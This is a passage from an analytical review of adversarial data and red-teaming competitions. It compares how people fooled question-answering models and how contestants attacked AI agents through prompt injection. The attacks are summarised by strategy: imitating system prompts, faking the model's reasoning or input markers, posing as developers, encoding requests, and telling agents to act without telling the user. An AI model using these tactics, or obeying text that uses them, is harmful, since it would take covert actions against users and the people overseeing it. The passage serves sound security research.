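| Who | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| When | 13% | 9% | 4% |

People trying to fool BERT asked fewer "when" questions than people who weren't, presumably because they noticed that BERT was good at dates. The "when" questions they did ask also failed to fool it more often than their other questions. Each effect accounts for roughly half of the fall in the share of "when" questions, from 13% of questions written without a model to 4% of those that fooled BERT. Questions about dates followed almost the same pattern for ELECTRA, falling from 223 without a model to 157 among all attempts and 86 among successful ones. A collection of successful attempts can therefore look about twice as skewed, compared with ordinary writing, as the behaviour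 of the people who produced it.

This is the clearest evidence in these datasets that having a model in the loop can narrow what people write. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that the incentives skew the questions towards whatever fools the model quickly. But the first word is a crude guide to how a question works, because "what" can introduce almost any question.

They then trained models on each set. On the adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa's share of exactly correct answers was 6 to 10 percentage points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on ordinary questions. On 11 of 12 existing question datasets, however, the version trained on questions that had fooled BERT did worse than the ordinary one, by up to 10 points. The exception was DROP, whose writers had also worked against a model. On both kinds of test, training on a random sample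 of the adversarial group's questions, including failed attempts, generally gave better results than training only on those that had fooled BERT.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that a single round was too short to show the benefits of adversarial training data. They ran 20 rounds of natural language inference, simplified to two labels, on ten passages. One group of writers worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round. The fixed model was about as easy to fool at the end as at the beginning, while the retrained one became harder to fool.

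To test the resulting data, Wallace and colleagues worked with five other researchers to write about 1,000 new hypotheses for the same ten passages, without interacting with a model. In the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, models trained on data from the group facing the updated model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary data, and models trained on the fixed-model data fell in between.

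Wallace and colleagues also report that writers facing the updated model produced the most diverse examples, with fewer artifacts than ordinary ones:

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words used | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other example (0 to 100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
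| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy without the premise | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The differences are in the claimed direction, but they are small, and some may have other explanations. The comparison used equal numbers of hypotheses but not equal amounts of text. The hypotheses in the last column are 20% longer than ordinary ones but contain only 8% more different words and 10% more different pairs, which the extra length alone could produce. The labels were also slightly less balanced in the ordinary data, which makes them easier to guess. A classifier without the premise beat the simplest possible guess by 17 points on the ordinary data, 13 on the fixed-model data and 15 on the updated-model data. Artifacts therefore became weaker, but by less than the raw accuracies suggest.

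The similarity scores are the most relevant to a study of attackers because they come closest to counting near-duplicates. Wallace and colleagues compared each hypothesis with the one most similar to it, measured by shared runs of words, and averaged the scores. Of the three groups, the one facing a fixed model wrote the most repetitive examples, by a small margin, and the one whose target kept changing wrote the least repetitive. This is the order to expect if people reuse a trick until it stops working.

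The two studies seem to disagree about whether adversarial data is better for training, but they differ in ways that explain most of it:

| | Kaushik and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answering questions from a passage | Natural language inference with two labels |
| Rounds | One | 20 |
| Passages | 10,000 | Ten |
| Main test | 12 datasets from elsewhere | New examples about the same ten passages |
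| Result | Ordinary data usually better | Adversarial data better after the early rounds |

The results depend on the number of rounds and the test set. Ordinary data also gave the best results in Wallace and colleagues' first four rounds. When they tested their final models on two datasets from elsewhere, all three kinds of training data gave about the same results as the starting model. Neither study found that adversarial writing generally helps with unfamiliar material.

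Kaushik and colleagues found a loss on such material, but Wallace and colleagues didn't. This may be because Wallace and colleagues added their examples to a model that had already learned the task from several large datasets, while Kaushik and colleagues' main comparison used models that learned it from the new questions alone. When Kaushik and colleagues also included their original 23,100 ordinary questions, the adversarial data caught up on some of the 12 datasets. The difference in task could also matter, but no one has run both designs on the same task.

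### Experts with a list of strategies

Crowdworkers may not be the best at finding unusual tricks. In 2022, a workshop held a contest where each team submitted 100 reading-comprehension questions meant to fool a fixed model. The contest ran on Dynabench, an open-source website where people write examples against a live model. Kaushik and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues had used the same software for their experiments.

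The winning team consisted mostly of linguists and computer scientists from the University of Texas at Austin. They started with a list of around thirty things that might confuse a model, based on research in linguistics and psychology (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022, *longhorns at DADC 2022*). The list included kinds of negation, sentences that mislead the reader until the last word, and questions about what someone believes. The team divided up the list, tried the strategies on practice passages, and recorded how often each strategy fooled the model and how often a passage allowed its use.

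The model coped well with most of the list. Only a few strategies fooled it more than half the time, and not on every passage. For its official questions, the team kept seven:

- distractors, such as asking about a minor character in a passage that is mostly about someone else
- arithmetic and comparison of numbers
- the order and timing of events
- sentences that mislead the reader until the end
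- pronouns and other words whose reference is hard to work out
- picking items from a list, or giving all of them
- common sense

The team reported that 62% of its questions fooled the model, though the organisers had not yet checked them. The experts had plenty of ideas, but because the contest counted successes, they deliberately narrowed their strategies after finding out what worked. Their final list would therefore be a poor measure of how many strategies they could think of.

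A second team, of three people with postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing, fooled the same model with 45 of its 100 questions. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) lists the five strategies they preferred. Two of these, relying on common sense and asking about things that appear several times in a passage, resemble the winners' strategies. The others were asking a question as a five-year-old might, requiring an understanding of the whole paragraph, and asking for a fuller answer than the model tended to give. They found the last strategy by noticing that the website's scoring often accepted incomplete answers as correct, and that the model had learned to keep its answers short.

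The teams also disagreed about distractors. Kovatchev and colleagues rank them among their most successful and easiest strategies, while Romero Diaz and colleagues found that the model usually picked the right name even when the passage contained several others. Both teams were experts attacking the same model for the same prize, yet their findings partly differed. Two teams are too few for a general conclusion.

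The winners felt that larger groups did better because they had more varied ideas. In the other team, however, larger groups needed more combined working time per success: 26 minutes for one person, 46 for a pair and 74 for a group of three. Group sessions might still produce more variety, but neither team measured that.

### Test sets made of one model's failures

All of these methods produce collections of examples that one model got wrong, and researchers often use these collections to test other models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects that one cannot infer how capable a model is from its score on such a test. Almost any model makes some mistakes, and it will score zero on a test made only of those, whether it fails on half of all ordinary examples or one in a million. Very similar models will also do badly.

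A competent person could also score zero on a dataset built this way. Careful readers often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, so someone could collect only the cases where a particular reader disagrees with the majority, and that reader would get every one wrong. Bowman gives examples of papers that overlooked this problem, including one that cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation.

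Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that adversarial test sets guarantee low scores for current models but obscure the abilities a test should measure. They say researchers should work on test sets that are larger, better designed and more reliably labelled.

Kovatchev and colleagues offer a partial reply. They accept that their questions are unusual, because people normally try to make themselves easy to understand. But they argue that people can also say and understand surprising things, so a system that is said to understand language should cope with them. They also say that each strategy tests a recognisable skill, such as reasoning about time. These are good reasons to fix the failures, but they don't answer Bowman's point about scores, because they don't show how often the model fails at those skills in general.

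A more practical defence is to use these tests only for comparing models, which Bowman treats as a largely separate issue. Even that is risky when the writers had targeted one of the models. In the second round of ANLI, the version of RoBERTa they had attacked got 19.3% right, while BERT, the weaker model on SNLI and MultiNLI, got 32.6% after training on the first round. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) also reports that such tests lower scores for models in general, but most for the model used to build the test.

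Wallace and colleagues collected training data from people trying to fool a model, but had experts write the test without one. This avoids the objection, though the experts' habits then determine what the test contains.

The objection applies equally to counts of styles among successful attacks. In ANLI's first round, 41% of successes involved numbers, but writers facing Wikipedia passages may have tried numbers more often than other approaches. The figure doesn't show that BERT failed on 41% of numerical examples, or even that it failed on them more often than on others. To find out whether it did, one also needs the failed attempts, with the same labels. A set containing only successful attacks also has a 100% attack success rate against its original target, whatever share of all attempts worked.

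### How far the writers converged

There is little evidence here that people soon run out of tricks. ANLI's successful attacks stayed spread over all five broad types, the questions in *Beat the AI* were more varied than SQuAD's, and the Texas team had far more strategies than it used. There is better evidence for a weaker kind of convergence, in which people learn what the current model gets wrong and do more of it. Kaushik and colleagues found this directly in their randomised groups. In their figures, the model's own weaknesses also make the successful attacks look more uniform than the attempts.

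How long the target model stays the same probably affects the variety of attacks a good deal, because people can keep reusing a trick until retraining stops it from working. Wallace and colleagues' similarity scores fit this explanation, but the gap between the fixed and updated models was only 2.4 points out of 100. None of these studies counted how many different tricks each writer tried, so they can't show whether the variety came from individuals using many tricks or from many people each relying on one.

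## Public competitions to attack AI agents

Public competitions have produced far more attacks than the dataset projects did, and recent competitions target agents with tools. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the main reason for holding them, which is that real attackers keep adapting to new models and defences, so a fixed set of test attacks soon goes out of date. Organisers also tend to keep the failed attempts, so researchers can compare what people tried with what worked.

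### Two contests from 2023

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes HackAPrompt, a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In each of its ten challenges, entrants filled a gap in a developer's prompt that gave the model a task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Their text had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The models had no tools, so these were attacks on chatbots rather than agents.

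Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques from the competition and earlier papers. The techniques include telling the model to ignore its instructions, giving it invented examples to imitate, and forbidding the words it would need to refuse. One team discovered that thousands of characters of filler left the model no room to add anything after the required phrase, and leaderboard scores then rose sharply.

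To estimate how common each technique was, the researchers had GPT-4 label 1,000 prompts, and its labels matched their own about 75% of the time. Almost every prompt contained a simple or compound instruction, which is hard to avoid when the aim is to make a model print something. According to the paper's text, the next most common technique was telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, but the chart's caption says it was context continuation, in which the attacker first adds text that fits the original prompt. Even without this inconsistency, the ranking would be uncertain because GPT-4 and the researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the labels.

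*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected 126,808 attacks, 69,906 of them distinct, from an online game. Each player wrote a prompt telling a model to guard a bank account, and tried to get the model to open other players' accounts. The researchers ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words they share, on 3,912 successful attacks, and reduced the resulting 41 topics by hand to 16 strategies. The most common were asking directly (374 attacks), opening with long runs of repeated characters (304), making the model begin its reply with a set phrase (221), and claiming that the preceding text was ambiguous or wrong (193).

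The effective number of strategies, calculated from all 16 counts, is about 11, which is a fairly even spread. But the counts add up to only 1,839, so more than half of the successful attacks have no strategy label. The unlabelled attacks may be too unusual to group, or they may use familiar strategies in wording that the topic model failed to match.

The popular strategies also changed from week to week. Most players began by asking directly. Later, many adopted a role-play in which the model was a sentient door, and after that a rare string that the model could not process normally. Toyer and colleagues call these strategies "viral". Players could read the attacks used against their own accounts and copy the parts that worked. Attacks counted over all nine weeks will therefore look more varied than those from any one week.

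### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the Agent Red Teaming challenge, a competition with 1.8 million attempts. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it on its website in March and April 2025, and participants attacked agents built from 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent simulated tools and rules that attackers tried to make it break. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker had to pose as one patient and obtain another's records.

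The paper describes three styles as among the most common:

- imitating the developer's system prompt, either to add an exception to one rule or to replace all the rules
- inserting text that looks like the model's own reasoning and has already decided to comply
- pretending that a new session has begun or that details of the current session have changed

Attacks that imitated system prompts succeeded against every model and in every scenario. The paper doesn't give each style's share of the attacks, so the label "common" reflects the judgement of people who had read many attacks.

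The organisers looked for universal attacks, which are templates that work on several scenarios and models with small changes. They embedded every successful single-message attack, linked two attacks if they had different target scenarios and a cosine similarity above 0.9, and treated each connected group as a template. One template, which had a slot for any harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

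Most attacks, however, were tailored to one scenario and one model. Many of these could still share a style without being linked. For example, two attacks that both imitate a system prompt can easily fall below the 0.9 threshold for linking if most of their text is about different companies and tools.

How an attack reached the agent seems to have mattered a great deal. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions with an agent on average, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The success rate per attempt was lower, about 3%, presumably because a session could contain several attempts. Differences between the scenarios may explain part of the gap between indirect and direct injections, but the gap is much larger than any difference between common styles in the competition that followed.

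### Indirect attacks on 13 models

That competition provides the most detailed evidence on styles. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues describe it in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). Over three weeks, 464 participants on the same website attempted 271,588 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

All the attacks were indirect, meaning that the participant filled in a blank in something the agent was about to read, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools such as email or home controls, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The main results leave out four pilot scenarios.

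Participants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. The agent then had one turn. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Participants could try an attack many times before asking for a verdict. The totals count identical texts only once for each model-scenario pair, but a text counts again if one character is changed or if it is sent to another model. The 271,588 attempts therefore contain fewer distinct texts and even fewer distinct ideas.

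### From 150,000 descriptions to 27 strategies

Dziemian and colleagues built their list of strategies from the attacks themselves:

1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, tagged each attack with up to eight strategies and described them, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions.
2. An embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into nearly 1,000 groups.
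3. Gemini 3 Flash read ten random descriptions from each group and wrote a name and summary for the group.
4. A larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, cut the list to a small number of strategies. The researchers then checked these by hand and settled on 27.
5. They assigned the 27 strategies back to all the attempts, at an average of about four per attempt.

These are the ten most used, with the success rate as a share of the attempts that used each one:

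| Strategy | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a plausible reason for the action | 138,511 | 51% | 3.5% |
| Telling the agent to act without mentioning it | 119,485 | 44% | 3.0% |
| Posing as an administrator, a developer or the user | 111,270 | 41% | 3.4% |
| Hiding the instruction in ordinary-looking content | 103,305 | 38% | 3.4% |
| Imitating the developer's system prompt | 81,879 | 30% | 3.6% |
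| Claiming urgency | 64,244 | 24% | 3.3% |
| Inventing earlier messages between user and agent | 56,909 | 21% | 3.7% |
| Faking the markers that separate parts of the input | 56,603 | 21% | 4.0% |
| Openly ordering the agent to break its rules | 50,086 | 18% | 3.4% |
| Claiming that the user's own task requires the action | 41,416 | 15% | 3.1% |

These ten account for 76% of all the labels. The other 17 include invented error messages, promises and threats, false endorsements from other people, and emotional appeals, which were the rarest at 1,152 attempts. If each label counts as one item, the effective number of strategies is 17.6 out of a possible 27. People clearly favoured some strategies, but their attempts were spread across far more than two or three.

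Some of the most common tactics are also not distinct styles of persuading or confusing a model. Telling the agent to keep quiet is an obvious response to a competition that required concealment, and its 44% share would probably fall without that rule. "Giving a plausible reason" is broad enough to cover much of what anyone would call persuasion.

The mix of styles is almost the same among successful attacks as among all attempts. Of the 27 strategies, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so each one's share of the successes is close to its share of the attempts. Multiplying each strategy's attempt count by its success rate gives an effective number of about 17.7 strategies among the successes. In Kaushik and colleagues' study of question writers, by contrast, successful questions were about twice as skewed as the attempts. The difference may be real, or the 27 broad and overlapping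 labels may be too coarse to show which kinds of attack succeed more often.

The same multiplication gives about 4.3 labels per successful attack, compared with 4.0 for attempts in general. Combining more strategies may help a little, but longer texts may also receive more labels because of their length.

Fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, followed by telling the agent to switch off its caution (4.1%) and offering rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). These differences are too small to rank the strategies reliably. With about 14,000 attempts, the margin of error on a rate of 4.3% would be about 0.3 points either way if the attempts were independent, and it is probably larger because people repeated their own attacks. The organisers had also switched off the reasoning mode of most models, so fake reasoning might do better or worse against models that reason before they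 act.

A strategy's popularity was a poor guide to its success. About one attempt in eight redefined ordinary words to make a harmful action sound harmless, but only 1.9% of these attempts worked. Some of the people using this strategy may have been stuck on a hard scenario where nothing else worked either.

### Different settings, different leading strategies

Dziemian and colleagues ranked the strategies separately for tool use, coding and computer use. Only one strategy, attaching a harmful shell command to harmless ones, was in the top three for more than one of these categories.

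They attribute this to the attackers' goals, which is plausible. In a tool-use scenario, the attacker needs the agent to make one particular tool call with the right details. A coding agent has to run a command or change a file, and a computer-use agent has to click something or open a page. Text that imitates a tool call suits the tool-use goal much better than the computer-use goal.

Differences between the models may also have affected the rankings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16.2% of the computer-use attacks succeeded, nearly twice the rate for tool use. Three of the 13 models could not be tested in computer-use scenarios because they don't accept images. Any strategy that people happened to use on Gemini in those scenarios would have ranked high whatever its merits. Most success rates are also so close together that chance will decide some of the top three places. The rankings are therefore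 weak evidence that each kind of agent has its own weakness. They are stronger evidence against assuming that a count of attack styles from coding agents also holds for agents that browse the web.

### Five templates and their writers

To look for near-duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues embedded the successful attacks and linked those with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They kept the connected groups that spanned at least three scenarios, and found five:

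| Template | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Writers | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated world with a fake control panel | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 0.920 |
| A formal document that claims to replace the usual rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.829 |
| High-priority rules set off with lines and emoji | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Invented ethical modes that decide how to read the rules | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.991 |
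| Ordinary content, such as a job application, followed by commands | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0.845 |

The five groups contain 117 attacks, but it is unclear how many attacks were searched to find them. The paper refers both to "all successful attacks", of which there were 8,648, and to links across "the entire benchmark", a curated set of 2,679. The groups make up 1.4% of all successful attacks or 4.4% of the curated set.

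The curated set contains up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, so it overrepresents pairs where attacks rarely succeeded. If the researchers searched only this set, the full data probably contain more copies of the same five templates.

The low percentages show that few successful attacks used a template that someone had carried, nearly word for word, across several scenarios. Neither percentage is the overall rate of near-duplicates, because a group had to span three scenarios to be counted. If an attacker made 50 small variations on one text for a single scenario, they would not appear in the table. The search would also miss a template whose wording changed a lot from one scenario to the next.

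Most of this copying was people reusing their own work. Four people wrote all 98 attacks in the first four groups. Only the job-application group had several writers, so only that group could show convergence between people. Its nine writers may have had the same idea independently, though Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants may also have used techniques they already knew from elsewhere.

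A single person can make a style look popular. About 340 successful attacks were labeled as simulations and games (3.7% of 9,263 attempts). The 63 control-panel attacks use one person's template. If they come from the full set of successes, they make up less than a fifth of that style. If they come from the curated set, which has just under a third of the successes, they could make up more than half.

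The 50 most active participants, about 11% of the total, made roughly 88% of the contest's attempts, averaging about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. The top 50 also account for about 88% of the successes. If these are the same 50 people, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the others, and their large share of the successes came more from persistence than from skill. Either way, the table of strategies mainly describes the strategies that a few dozen people preferred.

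The attack success rate stayed roughly constant over time for every model. Participants could have sustained it by reusing good templates as well as by having new ideas, and the number of successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose most steeply when participants discovered templates that worked widely.

### Attacks that work on other models

The number of successful attacks varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was compromised in 8.5% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5%. Attacks on Gemini made up almost a fifth of all successes, and attacks on Opus less than 1%. Counting the styles of successful attacks therefore mostly shows what works on the more vulnerable models.

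Attacks on weak and strong models also seem to differ. Dziemian and colleagues reran the curated attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that beat Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern was similar a year earlier in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, where attacks that beat the more robust models were the most likely to work on other models.

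Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and CAISI mentions shared weaknesses as a possible explanation for the universal attacks. But the one-way pattern could arise without such weaknesses, because an attack that gets past a strong defence will usually get past a weak one too. Comparing the strategy labels of attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenarios could show whether the styles differ.

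Fake reasoning was among the three most successful strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models alike. Faking the markers between parts of the input worked especially well against OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while some strategies that ranked lower overall worked against the open-weight models.

Many attacks did not work reliably even on the model they had originally beaten, although at least half succeeded again on some models, including the Claude and GPT families. Some of the original successes were partly luck, as with the retrained question-answering models in *Beat the AI*.

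### An email assistant with defences

The competition in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) had a narrower task but added defences. It simulated an email assistant that answered a fixed request, such as summarising the ten most recent messages. Participants wrote one of the emails, which had to make the assistant send a message with set contents to a set address without a defence detecting the attack. They knew how the defences worked but saw only which stages of the attack had succeeded, not the model's replies.

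The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 combinations of task, model and defence. The second ran in March and April 2025 and had 24 combinations, with stronger defences and a blocklist that rejected successful sentences from the first phase and close paraphrases. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions containing 208,095 distinct texts. Participants often sent the same text to several combinations, or sent it again because the models' responses varied.

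Fewer than 1% of the submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. Submissions that a defence detected got the model to call the email tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected ones, so the texts that worked best on the model were also easier to spot. An attacker has to compromise between influencing the model and avoiding detection, and the right balance depends on the defence. Teams that eventually beat a simple text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions before their first success, compared with 506 for teams that beat a language model that checked each email for attacks.

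Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the texts are diverse, partly because so many people took part. They grouped the texts by word use into 500 clusters, and even the 20 largest held only 1,000 to 3,000 texts each. A different algorithm found 198 clusters and left out 92,615 texts that resembled no group.

This is good evidence that the wording varied, but weak evidence about styles. The researchers chose to make 500 clusters, and splitting any large collection into that many will make each one small. Clustering by word counts also separates two emails that use the same trick on different subjects. The blocklist required new wording in the second phase, though that phase supplied less than a fifth of the distinct texts.

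After one leading team found an email structure that worked, it had a language model write new emails with the same structure in different words, so the wording varied while the style stayed the same. About one in 10 to 15 of these emails succeeded. Another leading team used conversations written by GPT. The collection is therefore not purely human-written, and some of its variety in wording came from models.

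Five of the top-ranked teams described their methods, and their accounts are the best evidence of convergence from any of the competitions. All five imitated the markers that separate the user's message from other parts of the input. In the second phase, the organisers removed the models' real markers from incoming emails, and the two teams from that phase used lookalikes or other tags instead. Similar tricks were prominent in the Agent Red Teaming challenge and in the competition on 13 models, where 30% of attempts imitated a system prompt and 21% faked the markers.

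The successful teams shared a core method but differed in what they added to it. Depending on the defence they faced, they used other languages, deliberate misspellings, invented summaries, or text that imitated a detector's verdict. Five self-reported accounts from prize-winners can't show how common the method was among the other participants. One team also warned that relying on prompts that worked well had sometimes kept it from exploring alternatives.

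The researchers also had GPT-5.4 extract a list of 12 families of technique from the successful attacks of the second phase. They have not labelled the 208,095 texts by family, so we can't tell from the list how common each family is. GPT-5.4 then used the list to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

The human attacks also worked on models that were not in the competition, succeeding in 58% of tests against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Fewer than 5% of attacks had succeeded against SecAlign in earlier test sets, many of which, according to Abdelnabi and colleagues, rely on a few fixed templates. When GPT-4o acted as a data-analysis agent instead, 37% of the attacks still succeeded, so many of them did not depend on the email setting.

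### A contest with one point per challenge

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) studies a ten-day contest that the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Nearly all of these active players solved the introductory challenge, but only 74 (34%) solved the last one, which required several steps. The median active player solved ten challenges, and 72 people solved all 11.

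Success was much less concentrated in this competition than in the one on 13 models, where 11% of the participants had 88% of the successes. The 72 people who solved all 11 challenges were a third of the active players and accounted for 45% of the 1,772 solves. The rules explain much of the difference, because nobody here could score more than 11 solves, while participants in the other competition could add successes indefinitely. Counting every success gives the most weight to the most persistent attackers, whereas counting each person once per challenge shows that many people could do most of the tasks.

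The paper also reports that disguising requests with encodings or unusual formats reliably got past filters, and that players found it easier to manipulate a model's output than to extract data. The logs behind the analysis record when players started and solved each challenge, but not what they wrote, so they can't show which formats worked. The comparison of task types is based on two manipulation challenges, solved by an average of 82.5% of active players, and nine extraction challenges, solved by an average of 74.6%. The extraction average is lower partly because it includes the difficult final challenge.

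### Who takes part and who writes the list

The contestants all chose to take part, and many were competing for money. Someone who is good at one trick has little reason to use the others they know. The two Gray Swan competitions may also have shared many participants, so the similar styles found in both are not fully independent evidence. People who follow this field have probably read about the same tricks, so their attacks might be more alike than those of people who don't. But experienced contestants also know more tricks than beginners, so it is hard to say whether self-selection makes attackers look more or less varied.

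The lengths of the strategy lists don't show whether attacks cluster around a few styles either, because each list came from a different procedure. For LLMail-Inject and the 2026 competition, a language model did most of the merging. Dziemian and colleagues also say some participants may have used a single strategy for many attempts. The researchers kept these attempts because they saw no clear way to remove them.

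Researchers could count each person at most once per strategy. They could try this with LLMail-Inject, whose public data include a team code with each text. They would still have to label the texts by style, but they could then see how many teams used each style and whether a typical team relied on one or several.

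## Attack texts from many sources labelled with one scheme

The competitions' lists of styles can't be compared directly, because they leave out different styles. HackAPrompt's list has no category for social engineering. The organisers of LLMail-Inject labelled attacks with three types (direct instructions, obfuscation and social engineering), none of which is for text that imitates a system message. Each competition's counts therefore can't show how often competitors used the style its list omits. Researchers also use different names for the same method. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to extract attacks from 932 security papers, and found one well-known method of generating attack texts under 29 names.

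Damianakis and Psounis tried to avoid this problem by labelling texts from many sources with a single scheme, PIAtlas, published in October 2026. They merged twenty public datasets, containing 868,374 texts in total, and removed exact duplicates, which made up nearly half. They labelled 8,663 of the remaining 444,498 texts.

### The six classes

PIAtlas describes a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each depending on a different part of the text. It defines a class for each part that an attacker can change, rather than starting from a grouping of known attacks. The last column applies the classes to the example of the email assistant and the meeting notes.

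| Class | What the attacker changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Cancelling earlier instructions, or adding a step to the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Formatting the request as a system notice or a tool's output |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | Encoding the request or writing it in another language |
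| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the head of the company, or to have a deadline |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | Giving the assistant a character to play, or declaring a test mode |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Dictating the first words of the reply, or forbidding a refusal |

Each class contains several of the 34 techniques. Obfuscation, for example, includes encoding, switching languages and burying the instruction in filler. A text gets a label for every class and technique that applies to it, so a false claim of authority inside a fake system notice counts as both social engineering and structural spoofing.

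Every injection contains an instruction, so a text that fits no other class still counts as instruction manipulation. This weakens one of Damianakis and Psounis's arguments for the scheme, that none of the 1,488 categories they collected from earlier schemes needed a seventh class. Few categories could have needed one, because a category could go into the catch-all class, or outside the scheme altogether if it described a goal or a delivery method.

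Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, labelled the texts one at a time, listing the techniques it found and quoting the words that showed each one. The first author then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels or where the texts came from. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with F1 scores of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. But the model and the author chose exactly the same classes for only 87% of the texts, and exactly the same techniques for only 56%. The model applied some classes a little too often, finding obfuscation in 110 of the 300 texts and social engineering in 142, compared with the author's 100 and 131.

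The only human labeller was one of the scheme's designers. The check therefore shows that the model applied the scheme as its designers meant it, but other researchers might categorise the attacks differently. Iyer and colleagues tested their own scheme, which sorts attacks by target and technique, by having a second model relabel 200 attacks. The second model chose the same target for 94.5% of them, but the same combination of target and technique for only 80.5%, so technique seems harder to agree on than target.

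### Benchmarks and a defended email assistant

The labelled texts are templates, meaning attack texts with a placeholder in place of the attacker's request. One set has 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tests for comparing models and defences. The other has 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject, a competition whose entrants tried to get past working defences.

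Of the 4,663 benchmark templates, 2,000 come from Agent Security Bench (ASB), which puts each of 400 tool names into five wrappers. The third column gives the benchmark figures without ASB, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Class | All benchmarks | Without ASB | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
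| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers facing a defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. The figures for structural spoofing and obfuscation support this well. Both gaps are large with or without ASB. They also hardly change when the researchers use the human check to correct the labels, which lowers obfuscation in LLMail-Inject from 69% to 63%.

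The other two contrasts are much weaker. Without ASB, social engineering appears in about half of the benchmark templates, and the human check lowers the competition's figure from 67% to 59%, so little of the gap is left. Nearly nine-tenths of the benchmark examples of scenario framing come from BrowseSafe, which tests AI browsers. Without BrowseSafe and ASB, scenario framing appears in about 5% of the benchmark templates, hardly more than in the competition.

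ASB's repeated wrappers also make the benchmark attacks look simpler. The median template combines two classes and three techniques, and 77% of templates use only one or two classes. Without ASB, that share falls to about 59%. In LLMail-Inject it is 23%, so most of the competitors' texts combine three or more classes.

Attacks that combine more classes aren't necessarily more varied as a set, because people can keep using the same combination. If each class label counts as one item, the effective number of classes is 3.9 for all the benchmarks and 4.6 for LLMail-Inject, out of a possible 6. But nearly every text has the instruction manipulation label. Without that class, the order reverses, with 4.1 for the benchmarks and 3.7 for LLMail-Inject, out of 5. It therefore isn't clear which set is more concentrated. In each set, two or three classes besides instruction manipulation are especially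 common, but they aren't the same ones in both.

### What the target and the defence contribute

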